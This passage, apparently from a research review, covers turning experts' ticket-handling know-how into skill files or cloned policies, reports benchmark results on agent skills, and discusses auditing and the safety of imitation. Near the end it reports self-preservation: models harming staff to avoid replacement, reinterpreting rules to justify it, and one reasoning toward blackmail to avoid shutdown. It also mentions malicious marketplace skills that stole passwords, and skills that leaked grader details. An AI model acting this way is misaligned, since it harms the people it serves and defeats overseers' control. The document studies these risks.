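The researchers then tested tips from three sources on new players and gave a fourth group no tip. In the version with a full staff, played by 1,317 people, the program's tip was that the chef should never plate. People who saw this tip averaged 22.5 steps in their last round, where perfect play takes 20. About 35 percent of them played perfectly, compared with 24 to 29 percent of the other groups.

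The kitchen without a chef (1,011 people) was much harder:

| How the tip was chosen | Tip | Effect in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement | The server should cook twice | 37.1 steps on average; 19% played perfectly (34 steps) |
| Vote by earlier players | The server should cook once | Better than no tip, but under 1% played perfectly |
| Most frequent difference from the best policy | The sous-chef should plate twice | Worse than no tip; under 1% played perfectly |

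The tip in the last row accurately describes the best policy, in which the sous-chef does plate twice, but it made people play worse. It concerns the end of the game, when it is too late to save much time. A true statement about what an expert does can therefore be bad advice for someone who doesn't do everything else the expert does.

The earlier players had noticed that the server should cook more, but not how much more. For the full kitchen, they had voted for "Strategically leave some workers idle", which is correct but too vague to follow, like some of the programmers' strategies.

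People were slower to accept the advice that the server should cook twice, because the server is very slow at cooking. Those who followed it also improved in ways it didn't mention. For example, they increasingly had the server chop exactly once, which is part of perfect play but wasn't in any tip. Bastani and colleagues conclude that people combined the tip with their own experience. Some of this improvement may have followed almost automatically, because with only two workers, giving the server more cooking changes what is left for both. But people who saw the other tips didn't make the same discoveries.

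These logs came from beginners, and the program used them to identify what beginners get wrong. The knowledge of how to play well came from the network, which was trained in a simulator. A ticket desk has no simulator that can calculate how much each of Dana's decisions worsened the outcome.

### Spreading a skill without writing it down

A company can also train a model on its records and let the model advise people directly. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied such a tool at a large software firm. It followed customer support chats and suggested replies, which workers could use or ignore. The firm introduced it to workers at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet.

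With the tool, workers resolved 14 percent more issues per hour on average. In the journal version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) put the figure at 15 percent, based on 5,172 workers. According to the 2023 paper, new and less skilled workers improved by 34 percent, and workers with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most experienced and skilled workers gained very little in productivity, and the quality of their conversations may have fallen.

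This pattern would be expected if the tool was passing on the practices of the best workers, who already knew them. The researchers offer two other pieces of evidence. First, less skilled workers began to write more like highly skilled ones, though they may simply have been pasting in the suggestions. Second, during software outages, when the tool made no suggestions, workers were still more productive than before they had it, especially if they had used it for longer or followed it more closely. This suggests that they had learned something, although people who follow suggestions closely may also try harder to learn.

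The study doesn't show that anyone recovered a procedure. The tool suggested replies for particular chats but didn't list what the best workers do differently. The workers who improved may not be able to explain what they learned any better than the experts could. To get a written procedure, someone would still have to work out what the suggested replies have in common.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report that the tool helped most with moderately rare problems, which a worker seldom meets but appear often enough in the training data. For very rare problems, the records may contain too few examples to learn from.

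The tool could also make future records worse. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the journal article's finding that top workers follow the suggestions more over time, even though this slightly lowers the quality of their conversations. If the firm later retrains the tool on those conversations, the new training data will contain less of the skill that made the original records valuable. According to the 2023 paper, firms generally don't pay their best workers for providing this data.

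### Agents that write up their own experience

Language models can turn a record into prose without a prepared vocabulary or dictionary. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can turn their own past attempts into useful skill files. Its 180 tasks cover six areas of work, such as fixing code and processing data. They form 30 families of six, and the tasks in each family share an underlying procedure.

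The agent first attempts three learning tasks from a family. After each attempt, a language model is called separately and given a condensed record of the agent's actions and the test results. It can write a skill file, revise an existing one or leave it unchanged. The researchers then freeze the files and give the agent three harder tasks. One places the problem within a broader request, one offers a tempting shortcut that passes superficial checks, and one requires several skills at once.

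The two important controls were an agent with no skill files or records, and an agent that could look up the condensed records of its earlier attempts but had no skill written from them. Other agents started from skill files that people had edited and deliberately left incomplete.

| What the agent could use on the harder tasks | Change in success rate compared with nothing, in percentage points |
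|---|---|
| Records of its own attempts | about +2.9 |
| Its own skill files, updated after every attempt | +0.4 |
| Its own skill files, revised only after failures | −2.6 |
| Human-edited skill files, updated after every attempt | +0.8 |
| Human-edited skill files, never revised | −2.4 |

These are averages over ten models, which solved about 35 percent of the harder tasks with no help. Each model attempted 90 of these tasks, so a gain of 0.4 points is about four more successes in 900 attempts, and the larger gain from the records is about 26. The differences are small and varied a lot between models.

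Still, the records did better on average than any kind of skill file, which suggests that the agents lost useful details when they summarised their experience. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, solved 49 percent of the learning tasks on a second try with skill files that it revised after failures, compared with 39 percent with no skill files. But on the harder tasks its success rate fell from 38 to 32 percent. The files apparently helped it repeat what it had already done, but not apply the procedure to other tasks.

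When Lei and colleagues required every update to include a script or reference material, the agents built larger libraries but on average did no better. Some of the extra material applied only to the task it came from.

These records contain an agent's own successes and mistakes, so the results may not apply to logs of a skilled person. A company could test this with the same comparison, giving one agent a procedure distilled from Dana's tickets and another the most similar past tickets, then seeing which handles new tickets better.

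### Ninety percent right

Suppose a program analyses 1,000 of Dana's tickets and produces the rule "Mark a ticket urgent if more than one person at the same customer cannot log in."

| Kind of ticket | Number | What Dana did | What the rule does | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine question or minor problem | 850 | Not urgent | Not urgent | 850 |
| Several people really locked out | 50 | Urgent | Urgent | 50 |
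| Large customer that always claims everyone is locked out | 60 | Not urgent | Urgent | 0 |
| Polite ticket from a customer about to leave | 30 | Urgent | Not urgent | 0 |
| Sign that someone has broken into an account | 10 | Urgent | Not urgent | 0 |

The rule matches 900 of Dana's 1,000 decisions, but it misses every break-in. A rule that never marked anything urgent would match 910. The first rule still sounds sensible, and Dana might well agree that it is what she does.

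Looking for a better match may not fix this. If the program can add only one exception, one for the large customer raises the match to 96 percent and one for break-ins raises it to only 91 percent, so a program that maximises the match will add the first. But if a needless rush costs the company 5 dollars and a missed break-in costs 20,000, the exception for the large customer saves 300 dollars and the one for break-ins saves 200,000. This is why Bastani and colleagues scored tips by how much they would improve the result.

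AI-Interpret could make the same mistake. The break-ins are 1 percent of the log, so if they formed their own cluster, the program would ignore it from the start. The polite tickets are 3 percent, but they would be among the first it discarded if the vocabulary couldn't describe them. As a safeguard, the method tests each rule in a simulator, and this rule would fail if the simulator counted the full harm of a break-in. Without a simulator, someone has to review the discarded tickets. They would be a good starting point for an interview with Dana, since her written rules don't yet account for them.

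So a single percentage is a poor measure of fidelity. A more useful report gives the match for each kind of decision, on tickets the program hasn't seen, and counts serious mistakes separately from harmless ones. The fidelity needed also depends on the purpose. The monkey's flowchart can ignore much of what the best policy does and still help a player, but an auditor who wants to know what a cloned model will do needs a procedure that also covers the rare cases.

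Even a perfect match doesn't prove that the rule captures Dana's reasons, as with the toll and the time in the driver's log. If only large companies in this log had several people locked out at once, no one can tell from the log whether Dana would treat a small firm the same way. To find out, someone could ask her about an invented ticket from a five-person firm. When the rule describes a cloned model, an auditor can run the model on thousands of altered tickets and look for cases where its output differs from the rule's.

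## Do written procedures help today's language-model agents?

In the tests by Lei and colleagues, agents gained little from skill files they had distilled from their own attempts. Files that people have selected and checked help much more. In SkillsBench, a test with 87 tasks, such files raised agents' average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. But the organisers chose tasks on which they expected skills to help, so the gain on everyday work is probably smaller.

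### What a skill file contains

A skill file is actually a folder. It must contain a text file called SKILL.md, and it can also hold scripts for the agent to run and documents for it to consult. The SKILL.md for Dana's ticket desk might look like this:

```
---
name: ticket-routing
description: How to choose the team and urgency for a new support ticket.
---
1. Run scripts/check_status.py to see whether there is an outage.
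2. If more than one person at the same customer cannot log in,
   send the ticket to accounts and mark it urgent.
3. Before marking a ticket urgent, look up the customer in
   references/large-customers.md. Some call everything an emergency.
4. If the customer reports a password change they did not make,
   send the ticket to security and mark it urgent.
```

An agent typically uses the file in three steps:

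1. At the start of a task, it receives only the name and description of each available skill.
2. If a description fits the task, the agent opens that SKILL.md, and the instructions become part of the text the model is working from.
3. The agent follows the instructions, running scripts or opening documents when it needs them.

An agent that loads skills on demand can have many available without reading them all, but it may miss the one it needs if that skill's description is vague. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's documentation for this way of loading skills.

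Reading a skill doesn't change a model's *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine what it writes, whereas fine-tuning does. *Learning by Doing* (2026) argues that fine-tuning needs rounds of training, is tied to one model, and is hard to inspect or undo. Dana's manager could undo a skill by deleting its folder, or copy it for use with another company's model. But the model has to read the skill again for every task, and it may ignore what it reads.

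Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, counted about two million skills, including some duplicates, in code repositories, marketplaces and partner companies' collections. Sixty percent of the skills they could download were a single file, and the median set of instructions was about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The average skill scored 6.2 on their 12-point quality scale, compared with 10.1 for the skills in their benchmark.

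### How SkillsBench works

The benchmark's 142 contributors submitted 400 tasks, and the organisers kept 87. One task is to identify which river stations are at risk of flooding, and another is to schedule factory jobs around machine maintenance. Contributors estimated that a typical specialist would need more than an hour for 81 of the tasks and more than four hours for 28. Each task comes with a reference solution and a script that checks the agent's output, so no language model has to judge the result.

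Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and a *harness*, the software that lets the model run commands and open files. Each combination attempted every task three times with skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs.

A skill that contained the answer would make the test worthless, so the organisers banned skills from including a task's file names, constants, expected outputs or exact commands. Each skill had to apply to a whole class of problems, and its author had to write it independently of the test. The task instructions couldn't mention which skill to use. An automated checker looked for leaks, and human reviewers then examined each submission.

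Even with these rules, some skills still help with the test itself. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks with the largest gains and found that some skills gave the exact file format that the checking script expects, or a property that it tests for. This kind of information is also useful at work, where a report in the wrong format may be useless. But part of the gain comes from knowing what the script checks rather than how to do the job.

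The choice of tasks also favours skills. The organisers rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance, and they used only skills in the top quarter for quality. They describe the result as an optimistic scenario. It does not show how much an average skill helps with an average task.

These details come from the fourth version of the paper. A version dated 16 March 2026 covered 84 tasks and seven combinations, and reported a rise from 24.3 to 40.6 percent. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that the tasks, and sometimes their instructions and skills, changed between releases, so scores from different releases aren't directly comparable. The organisers have continued to add results, and BenchFlow's *SkillsBench v1.1* describes an official leaderboard of 24 combinations, recalculated on 16 June 2026. The leaderboard excludes runs that hit the time limit.

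### Where the gains come from

Every combination did better with skills, but some gained far more than others.

| Model and harness | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OpenHands | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 |
| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
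| MiniMax M2.7, OpenHands | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |
| Average of all 18 | 33.9% | 50.5% | 16.6 |

The ten tasks with the largest gains account for almost half of the total improvement. They improved by 67 points on average, while the other 77 gained about 10 points each.

In the flood task, one of the ten, agents without skills tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and they passed 1.9 percent of the time. The skill named the US Geological Survey's standard distribution and gave the function calls for fitting it, and the pass rate rose to 68.5 percent. The agents could already write the code but didn't know which method the profession uses.

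In the March version, average gains by field ranged from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare. The 84 tasks were spread over 11 fields, so some of these averages depend on only a handful of tasks. The largest gain on any task in the fourth version, from 1.9 to 94.4 percent, was in software engineering. So the field may matter less than whether a task depends on a specific method or detail the model wouldn't come up with itself.

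Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, but never by more than 7.4 points, or four passes in 54 attempts. Some of these losses may be due to chance, but Li and colleagues found plausible causes in the agents' records. Some skills led agents to use an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked, or to abandon their own better approach. Others pointed them to software they couldn't debug. Li and colleagues recommend that a skill include a note on when it doesn't apply and a simpler fallback.

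Tasks with a few short skills showed larger gains than tasks with many skills or very long ones.

| Skills supplied with the task | Number of tasks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| One skill | 23 | 18.0 |
| Two or three skills | 43 | 19.0 |
| Four or more skills | 21 | 10.1 |
| Shortest quarter by length | 22 | 19.0 |
| Next quarter | 22 | 21.5 |
| Longer than that | 38 | 14.5 |
| Longest 5 percent | 5 | 0.7 |

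This is weaker evidence for short skills than it looks, because nobody gave agents short and long instructions for the same task. Complicated tasks may have more skills, and skills might help less with such tasks however short they are. The last row also covers only five tasks. Still, an agent can easily miss the one detail it needs in a long document.

Agents also have to open the skill. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened one in 90 percent of its runs with Gemini CLI but only 54 percent with OpenHands, where its gain from skills was about 6 points smaller. In the OpenHands runs where it didn't open a skill, it passed about 34 percent of the time, the same as without any skills. But Kimi K2.6 gained 20.6 points even though it opened a skill in only 58 percent of its runs.

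### When agents write their own

Li and colleagues also tested whether skills written by agents could replace the curated ones. In the first session, an agent received the task and Anthropic's guide to writing skills, with instructions to write reusable skills and not to solve the task. In a fresh session, an agent then attempted the task with only the new skills.

| Model and harness | No skills | Skills it wrote itself | Curated skills |
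|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

A model that writes down what it already knows adds no new information, so it isn't surprising that these skills didn't help. It is more surprising that they made results 8.1 to 11.5 points worse. Li and colleagues examined a small number of runs and found several reasons:

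- **The agent never opened the skills.** This happened in 10 of 12 examined runs with Codex and Gemini CLI.
- **Writing used up the run.** With Claude Code, both sessions shared one run. On a file conversion task, the writer produced a correct file as an experiment, but the run ended before the solver had submitted anything.
- **The skill contained a confident mistake.** One task was to work out an object's mass from a 3D scan. The agent's skill insisted that the scan was in millimetres, and the solver submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill warned against exactly this assumption.

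The first reason can't explain the loss, because a skill that the agent never opens should leave the result unchanged. Eight of Gemini CLI's 261 attempts have no score, which could account for up to 3 points of its 11.5-point loss. The mass example is also less clear than it seems, because the organisers later changed the checking script to accept an answer based on millimetres.

In the clearest success, a web page task, Claude Code passed every time with its own skill and never with the curated one. But the writer had worked with the task's own files, and the skill listed the faulty components and the labels that the checking script searches for, so it gave the answers to that one task rather than a procedure for similar ones.

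In the March version, skills that agents wrote themselves lowered the average by only 1.3 points across five combinations. The agent wrote down relevant knowledge just before solving the task, without the later two-session arrangement. The models and tasks also differed, so it isn't clear how much of the later version's larger loss comes from the two-session arrangement. Neither version shows a benefit from agents writing themselves instructions based on what they already know.

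### Skills by people and skills by models

Models can write useful skills under other conditions. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) put the skill directly into the prompt, so the model didn't have to open it. They tested 13 models on 382 workplace tasks from six job roles, and the models answered each task in a single call without tools. Each of the 22 skills had two versions, one that people adapted from public sources and one that a language model drafted as a broader reference.

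In the four roles where skills mattered most, the model-written skills did better in 37 of 52 comparisons and the handmade skills in 13. This result may differ from SkillsBench's because the writer and the reader could be different models, and a small model may learn something from a larger one's instructions. The handmade skills may also have been fairly easy to beat, because they were adapted from public material rather than developed through long interviews with experts.

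Belikova and colleagues report that having a skill raised the share of attempts that passed every test by only 2.8 points on average. This figure slightly overstates the benefit, because it counts whichever of the two versions did better for each model. When another model revised the handmade skills once, scores rose by a further 3.7 to 6.7 points, so editing a skill can matter more than having one.

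Revised skills don't always carry over to new kinds of work. Project managers and data scientists both use a skill for handling PDF files, but managers mostly need summaries and data scientists need to extract data. A version revised for one role's tasks improved results in that role but lowered them by 4.8 to 7.5 points in the other.

### Using guides that already exist

People have already published guides to many tasks, which could save experts the trouble of writing skills. Che, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *MMG2Skill*, tested this on 130 tasks in desktop software and the games Minecraft, Doudizhu and Mahjong. Six models attempted the tasks with no guide, with the original web pages, or with skills that each model had made from those pages. A model using skills could revise them after a failed attempt, up to a limit of five attempts. It never saw its score, so it had to judge from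 its own record whether it had succeeded.

| Average score | No guide | Original guide | Skill, first attempt | Skill, revised over up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop software | 42.7 | 42.8 | 51.1 | 55.7 |
| Minecraft | 43.9 | 42.2 | 43.9 | 66.1 |
| Doudizhu and Mahjong | 46.7 | 45.1 | 47.9 | 61.7 |

The original guides didn't help. They describe several related tasks at once and are written for a particular starting point. Their advice can also become wrong once an agent strays from the expected path. A human reader can adjust fairly easily. Turning a guide into a skill helped immediately with desktop software, where the steps match what is on the screen. Minecraft guides, by contrast, give recipes, but the player still has to work out what to do with the materials at hand.

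The last column isn't a fair comparison with the first, because an agent that can try five times would probably improve without a guide too. Che and colleagues partly address this by giving two of the models the same number of attempts with the original guide and a growing list of their past mistakes. These models still did worse on the desktop and Minecraft tasks than they did with revised skills. So rewriting the instructions seems to help beyond the extra attempts, although the table doesn't show how much.

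### Do agents follow the steps?

SkillsBench checks whether the agent's result is right, but not whether it followed the required steps. This isn't enough for many *standard operating procedures*, the written instructions that companies expect staff to follow exactly. If Dana's company requires an identity check before every password reset, an agent that skips the check has failed even if the customer was genuine.

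*AgentLTL* (2026) checks the record of an agent's tool calls against the rules of a procedure, and scores compliance separately from the correctness of the final answer. In its main experiment, the untrained model made many tool calls, but few of them led to a compliant or correct result. Reinforcement learning that rewarded both compliance and correctness raised accuracy by 43.8 percentage points and compliance by 21.3, with far fewer calls. The improvement extended to kinds of procedure that weren't in the training data, but the model still failed when a procedure had branches inside several layers of loops.

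Training can therefore improve how well agents follow written instructions. The test procedures come from templates, so they probably contain few of the vague words and unstated exceptions found in instructions for staff. An agent that scores well on them might still struggle with an instruction like "escalate if the customer seems upset".

### Procedures compared with fine-tuning

A company that wants an agent to do Dana's job could use her time to write a skill or to record demonstrations for fine-tuning. A fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of her time and the same model, test them on new kinds of tickets, and measure the cost of each.

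*LatentSkill* (2026) makes a similar but narrower comparison, using a small model with 8 billion weights in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. With a written skill in its prompt, the model completed 52.9 percent of tasks in familiar rooms and 56.0 percent in new ones. A fine-tuned version, with one small set of extra weights for all the tasks, completed 45.0 and 47.8 percent, about 8 points lower in both kinds of room.

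The paper's own method, which converts each written skill into a small change to the model's weights, did better than either. It beat putting the skill in the prompt by 21.4 points in familiar rooms and 13.4 in new ones. In another test, putting the skill in the prompt lowered the score from 10.3 to 6.7, possibly because the long text distracted the model from its current situation. A small model may therefore have trouble using instructions that a larger one could follow.

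These results don't settle the question for expert work. Household chores in a text game involve little of the judgement that makes Dana's job hard to write down, and the scores don't account for people's time. None of this evidence is a sound comparison of written procedures and fine-tuning on expert demonstrations.

The two methods differ clearly in how much training they need. In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026), adding a written skill improved the untrained model on every benchmark and at every model size. The paper's training methods needed thousands of attempts. One standard run used 7,680 (60 updates, each using 16 tasks with eight attempts per task). The model makes these attempts itself, so they take computing time but not an expert's time.

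Running an agent with skills can cost more or less than running it without them. In SkillsBench with OpenHands, skills lowered the average cost per attempt from $22.70 to $14.02 for Claude Opus 4.8 but raised it from $0.84 to $1.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skills can also let a company use a weaker model. MiniMax M2.7 with skills passed more often than its successor M3 did without them (34.9 versus 29.7 percent). These figures exclude the cost of writing and maintaining the skills, which may well be the largest expense for a task that an agent rarely does.

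A company may be able to use both written procedures and imitation. One method in the *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization* experiments trains a model with skills in its prompt and gradually removes the skills as the model improves. *SkillGym* (2026) turns human-written skills into practice tasks with automatic checks. These tasks produce records for fine-tuning and scores for reinforcement learning, so an expert's written procedure can be used to generate training data without the expert recording any demonstrations.

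Customer support would be a good place to run the missing comparison. The survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) lists a benchmark with 3,737 tasks based on 1,883 cloud-support tickets. Researchers could give one copy of a model skills written by support staff, fine-tune another copy on how those staff handled earlier tickets, and test both copies on problems that neither the skills nor the earlier tickets cover.

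### Does the gain shrink as models improve?

If better models already know what a skill would tell them, the gain should shrink. The 18 combinations in SkillsBench give only a little support to this idea. Sorting them by their pass rate without skills gives three groups of six:

| Combinations | Average without skills | Average gain in points | Share of failures that skills removed |
|---|---|---|---|
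| Strongest six | 45.0% | 13.4 | 25% |
| Middle six | 33.2% | 19.2 | 29% |
| Weakest six | 23.5% | 17.2 | 23% |

The middle group gained most. This may be because weak models struggle to carry out the instructions and strong ones need them less. Across all 18 combinations, the pass rate without skills has almost no correlation with the gain (−0.03). Leaving out the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, changes the correlation to −0.33, so the result depends heavily on a single model.

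Successive models from the same company show no clear trend either. In OpenHands, the gain fell from 11.1 points with Claude Opus 4.7 to 8.4 with Opus 4.8, but rose from 16.8 with MiniMax M2.7 to 23.3 with M3. The harness can matter as much as the model. Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code, its maker's harness, compared with 11.1 in OpenHands.

Newer models still benefit from written procedures. Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026), updated on 19 November, reports gains of 17.6 to 25.4 points for ten models. Gemini 3.7 Flash gained 21.0 points from about 45 percent, and the much weaker Qwen 3.8 27B gained 19.0 points from about 19 percent. The ten don't include the newest Claude or GPT models, so these results don't show whether the gain is shrinking for those.

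Even with a good written procedure, the best agent on Vals AI's list still falls short on about three tasks in ten. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has the highest score with skills, 69.8 percent at nine cents per test, while Claude Fable 5.1 scores 61.6 percent at $4.52.

Future models will probably need less help with methods that are already public, such as the standard statistics for floods. They are less likely to have information that isn't in any public text, such as which of Dana's customers call everything an emergency. Skills that contain a company's own knowledge should therefore stay useful for longer, but SkillsBench can't test this because its tasks come from public submissions.

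## Which can people check, and which is safer to train on?

A customer writes to the ticket desk that someone is sending invoices from her account, and nobody answers for two days. The company asks an auditor to find out what caused the delay. How much the auditor can learn depends on whether the desk's agent follows Dana's written instructions or is a clone trained on her past tickets.

The auditor can read written instructions. Dana's skill file has a step for customers who report a password change they didn't make, but this customer never mentioned a password. The auditor can reword the step to cover any sign that a stranger is using the account, then rerun the ticket to see whether it now goes to security. Rerunning last month's tickets would show whether the new wording sends anything else there by mistake.

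A clone has no such step to look up, so the auditor has to vary the details of real tickets and compare the results. The log may also show a likely cause, for example if Dana dealt with only two stolen accounts and both customers mentioned a password. But to correct the clone, engineers would have to add examples and retrain it, which could change how it handles other tickets.

| What the auditor wants to do | Written procedure | Cloned policy |
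|---|---|---|
| Find out what the system should do | Read it | Test many situations and infer a pattern |
| Test one part | Run a single step | Change one detail of the input |
| Find the cause of a fault | Look for the line, then change it and rerun the case | Look for similar cases in the training data |
| Correct it | Edit the line | Change the data and retrain |

The auditor can also approximate the clone with a model that people can read. For example, they could run the clone on perhaps 10,000 tickets and train a small decision tree to predict its decisions. As with rules extracted from a log, a high overall match can hide failures on rare tickets, such as those about stolen accounts.

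Testing has a similar problem with rare faults. Suppose the clone mishandles one in 1,000 reports of a stolen account. The chance that n independent tests all miss the fault is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37 percent after 1,000 tests. The auditor needs about 3,000 tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once. A fault that occurs once in a million cases requires about three million tests.

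### When the agent departs from the procedure

A written procedure describes an agent's behaviour only as far as the agent follows it. The SkillsBench and *AgentLTL* results showed that an agent may not open a skill or may not follow a procedure, so the auditor has to test the agent much as they would test a clone.

A model can also cite a rule while breaking it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on five written rules, then tested them as email agents at a fictional company, where each could harm the company or its staff to avoid being replaced. In their reasoning, the models sometimes reinterpreted the safety rules to justify the harm, which the researchers call policy misuse. The rate of policy misuse was 20 percent for Qwen2.5-32B and 6 percent for Qwen3-32B. An auditor who only checked whether the reasoning mentioned the rules could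 mistake these cases for compliance.

These models had learned the rules in training, so the figures may not apply to an agent that reads its instructions from a file. But written goals in a prompt can also lead to harmful behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model that had been instructed to serve American interests. The model reasoned that it couldn't do so if it were shut down, and concluded that it should use an executive's affair as leverage. The instructions didn't recommend blackmail, and whoever wrote them presumably saw no need to forbid it.

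Some steps are too important to depend on how the agent interprets the procedure. If every password reset requires an identity check, the company can build the reset tool so that it won't run until the check is recorded. The auditor can then inspect ordinary software for that step and use behavioural tests only for the steps that need judgement.

### Skill files from strangers

Companies can also download skills that other people have written. Zhou and colleagues list five sharing platforms, the largest of which has more than 700,000 skills. No company can read more than a tiny fraction of these. A skill that worked when its author published it can also fail later if software it depends on changes.

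*SoK*, a survey of skills for agents (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes a campaign that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a major marketplace. The skills stole cryptocurrency wallets, passwords saved in browsers and access keys for online services. Anyone could inspect the files, but that protects only people who inspect them or rely on someone who has.

Jiang and colleagues divide a skill into a condition for when it applies, a policy for what to do, a condition for when it is finished, and an interface through which other programs call it. An auditor can use this list to check whether each part is stated and correct. But their definition allows the policy to be text, code or a learned controller, so a skill may have a clear description even though its policy is a learned controller that imitates logged behaviour.

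Proposed ways to govern skills include trust levels, records of where a skill came from, and *sandboxing* (running a skill with access only to what it needs). If a company limits its ticket-routing skill to reading and forwarding tickets, the skill can't empty a bank account, even if its file contains flaws the company hasn't found.

### Is a copy of a person safe?

A clone that is hard to inspect might still be safe because of what it copies. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers a system that predicts what its user would do and does that. He says its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". A faithful copy of Dana wouldn't plot to take over the company unless Dana would.

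Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend a version of this idea. They examine six arguments that a very advanced program trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, and find all six unconvincing. Imitation training pushes a program towards being indistinguishable from a person, which they regard as a safe target. They think anyone who predicts that it will go wrong should show that each step in the prediction is plausible.

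How much safety this provides depends on how close the copy is. Suppose the probability of any event under the copy differs from its probability under the person by at most δ. If the person would cause some disaster with probability p, then

chance that the copy causes it ≤ p + δ

With p at one in a million and δ at 1 percent, the copy could cause the disaster about once in 100 runs. That is a weak guarantee, although most people would call the copy very accurate. A limit on the ratio would give a much stronger one. If the copy is at most three times as likely as the person to take any given action, the risk is at most three in a million.

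Cohen and other colleagues have worked on cautious imitators that aim for guarantees of this kind. The basic idea is to keep several models of the person and give each action only the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. The imitator hands the decision back to the person for the remaining probability. Here is an invented example with three models of what Dana does with a report of a stolen account:

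| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Cautious copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send to security | 95% | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| Send to the general queue | 5% | 8% | 10% | 5% |
| Close the ticket | 0% | 2% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask Dana | | | | 10% |

If one of the three models is right about Dana, the copy never takes an action by itself more often than she would. As it sees more of her decisions, it can discard bad models and ask her less often. The guarantee fails if none of the models is right, for example because Dana is using her status page, which none of them can access.

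### What a copy gets wrong

An accurate copy of a person has that person's faults. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, readers worried that people aren't safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, so copies of them wouldn't be either. Running a copy can create such circumstances. Dana has never been one of 10,000 identical employees working all night, so her log doesn't show how she would behave as one.

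*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* raises a different worry. People's decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that imitates them well has probably learned to plan, and its planning might serve aims slightly different from the person's. Cohen and Hutter's reply seems strong as long as the system acts indistinguishably from a person, because noticeably different aims would show in its behaviour. The reply is weaker for situations that never came up in training, where nothing has tested whether the aims match.

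Christiano's own objection is about ability. He imagines a person showing a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 percent of the time, in about three seconds, and the pile collapses the other 5 percent. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does.

Suppose the robot stacks slowly in a share q of trials and fails in the rest. Slow stacking never matches anything the person does, so the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing is

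(1 − q) × 0.05

This is largest when q is zero, so the best imitator fails every time. Christiano points out that other natural measures of similarity give the same result. The person wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but no demonstration shows this.

Something similar could happen at the ticket desk. Suppose Dana phones most customers before closing a refund ticket, but on busy days she closes a few without calling. A clone that can't make phone calls can still copy her closing tickets without calling. The more closely it is trained to match the behaviour it can copy, the more often it will close tickets this way, even though Dana rarely does so and would least want it copied.

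Christiano concludes that developers may have to reward good results or high ratings instead of similarity to the demonstrations. This would bring back the problems of maximising a score, which imitation was supposed to avoid. He also suggests letting a person use one AI system as a tool and training the next system to imitate the pair. This could improve the demonstrations, but the next system would still have to be able to do what the pair does.

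The argument from imitation also applies only partly to current agents. Kutasov and colleagues note that AI companies are rapidly expanding reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes. An agent may begin by learning to imitate human text, but after this training, matching human behaviour is no longer its only target.

### Judging the steps instead of the result

Written steps offer a different kind of safety, because people can judge each step before they know the outcome. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought (2022) contrast *process-based* systems, in which people supervise the reasoning steps, with *outcome-based* systems, which developers train on final results.

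One example of a process is finding out whether iron supplements would help a particular person. Someone first defines the question and searches for studies. They check whether each study answers that question, involved similar people, was a randomised trial and is free of serious flaws. They discard the studies that fail, then either summarise the rest or broaden the question and search again. A doctor can check any of these steps without waiting to see what happens to the patient.

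This helps most with tasks that take years to produce a result, since nobody can train a system by trying a 30-year policy thousands of times. It also removes a reason to cheat. A business adviser trained on recorded profits can gain by tampering with the accounts, but it gains nothing from this if it is trained instead to propose decisions that look good to a supervisor in advance. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* notes that the idea is now also called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The supervisor considers the long-term effects of each step, but the system gets no reward for causing them.

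The supervisor's judgement can still be a weak point. A system may learn to propose steps that only look good, much as models trained on rubrics learned to earn points with worse answers. People can also approve every step but miss the steps' combined effect, as the lung specialist behind PUFF sometimes did with his own rules.

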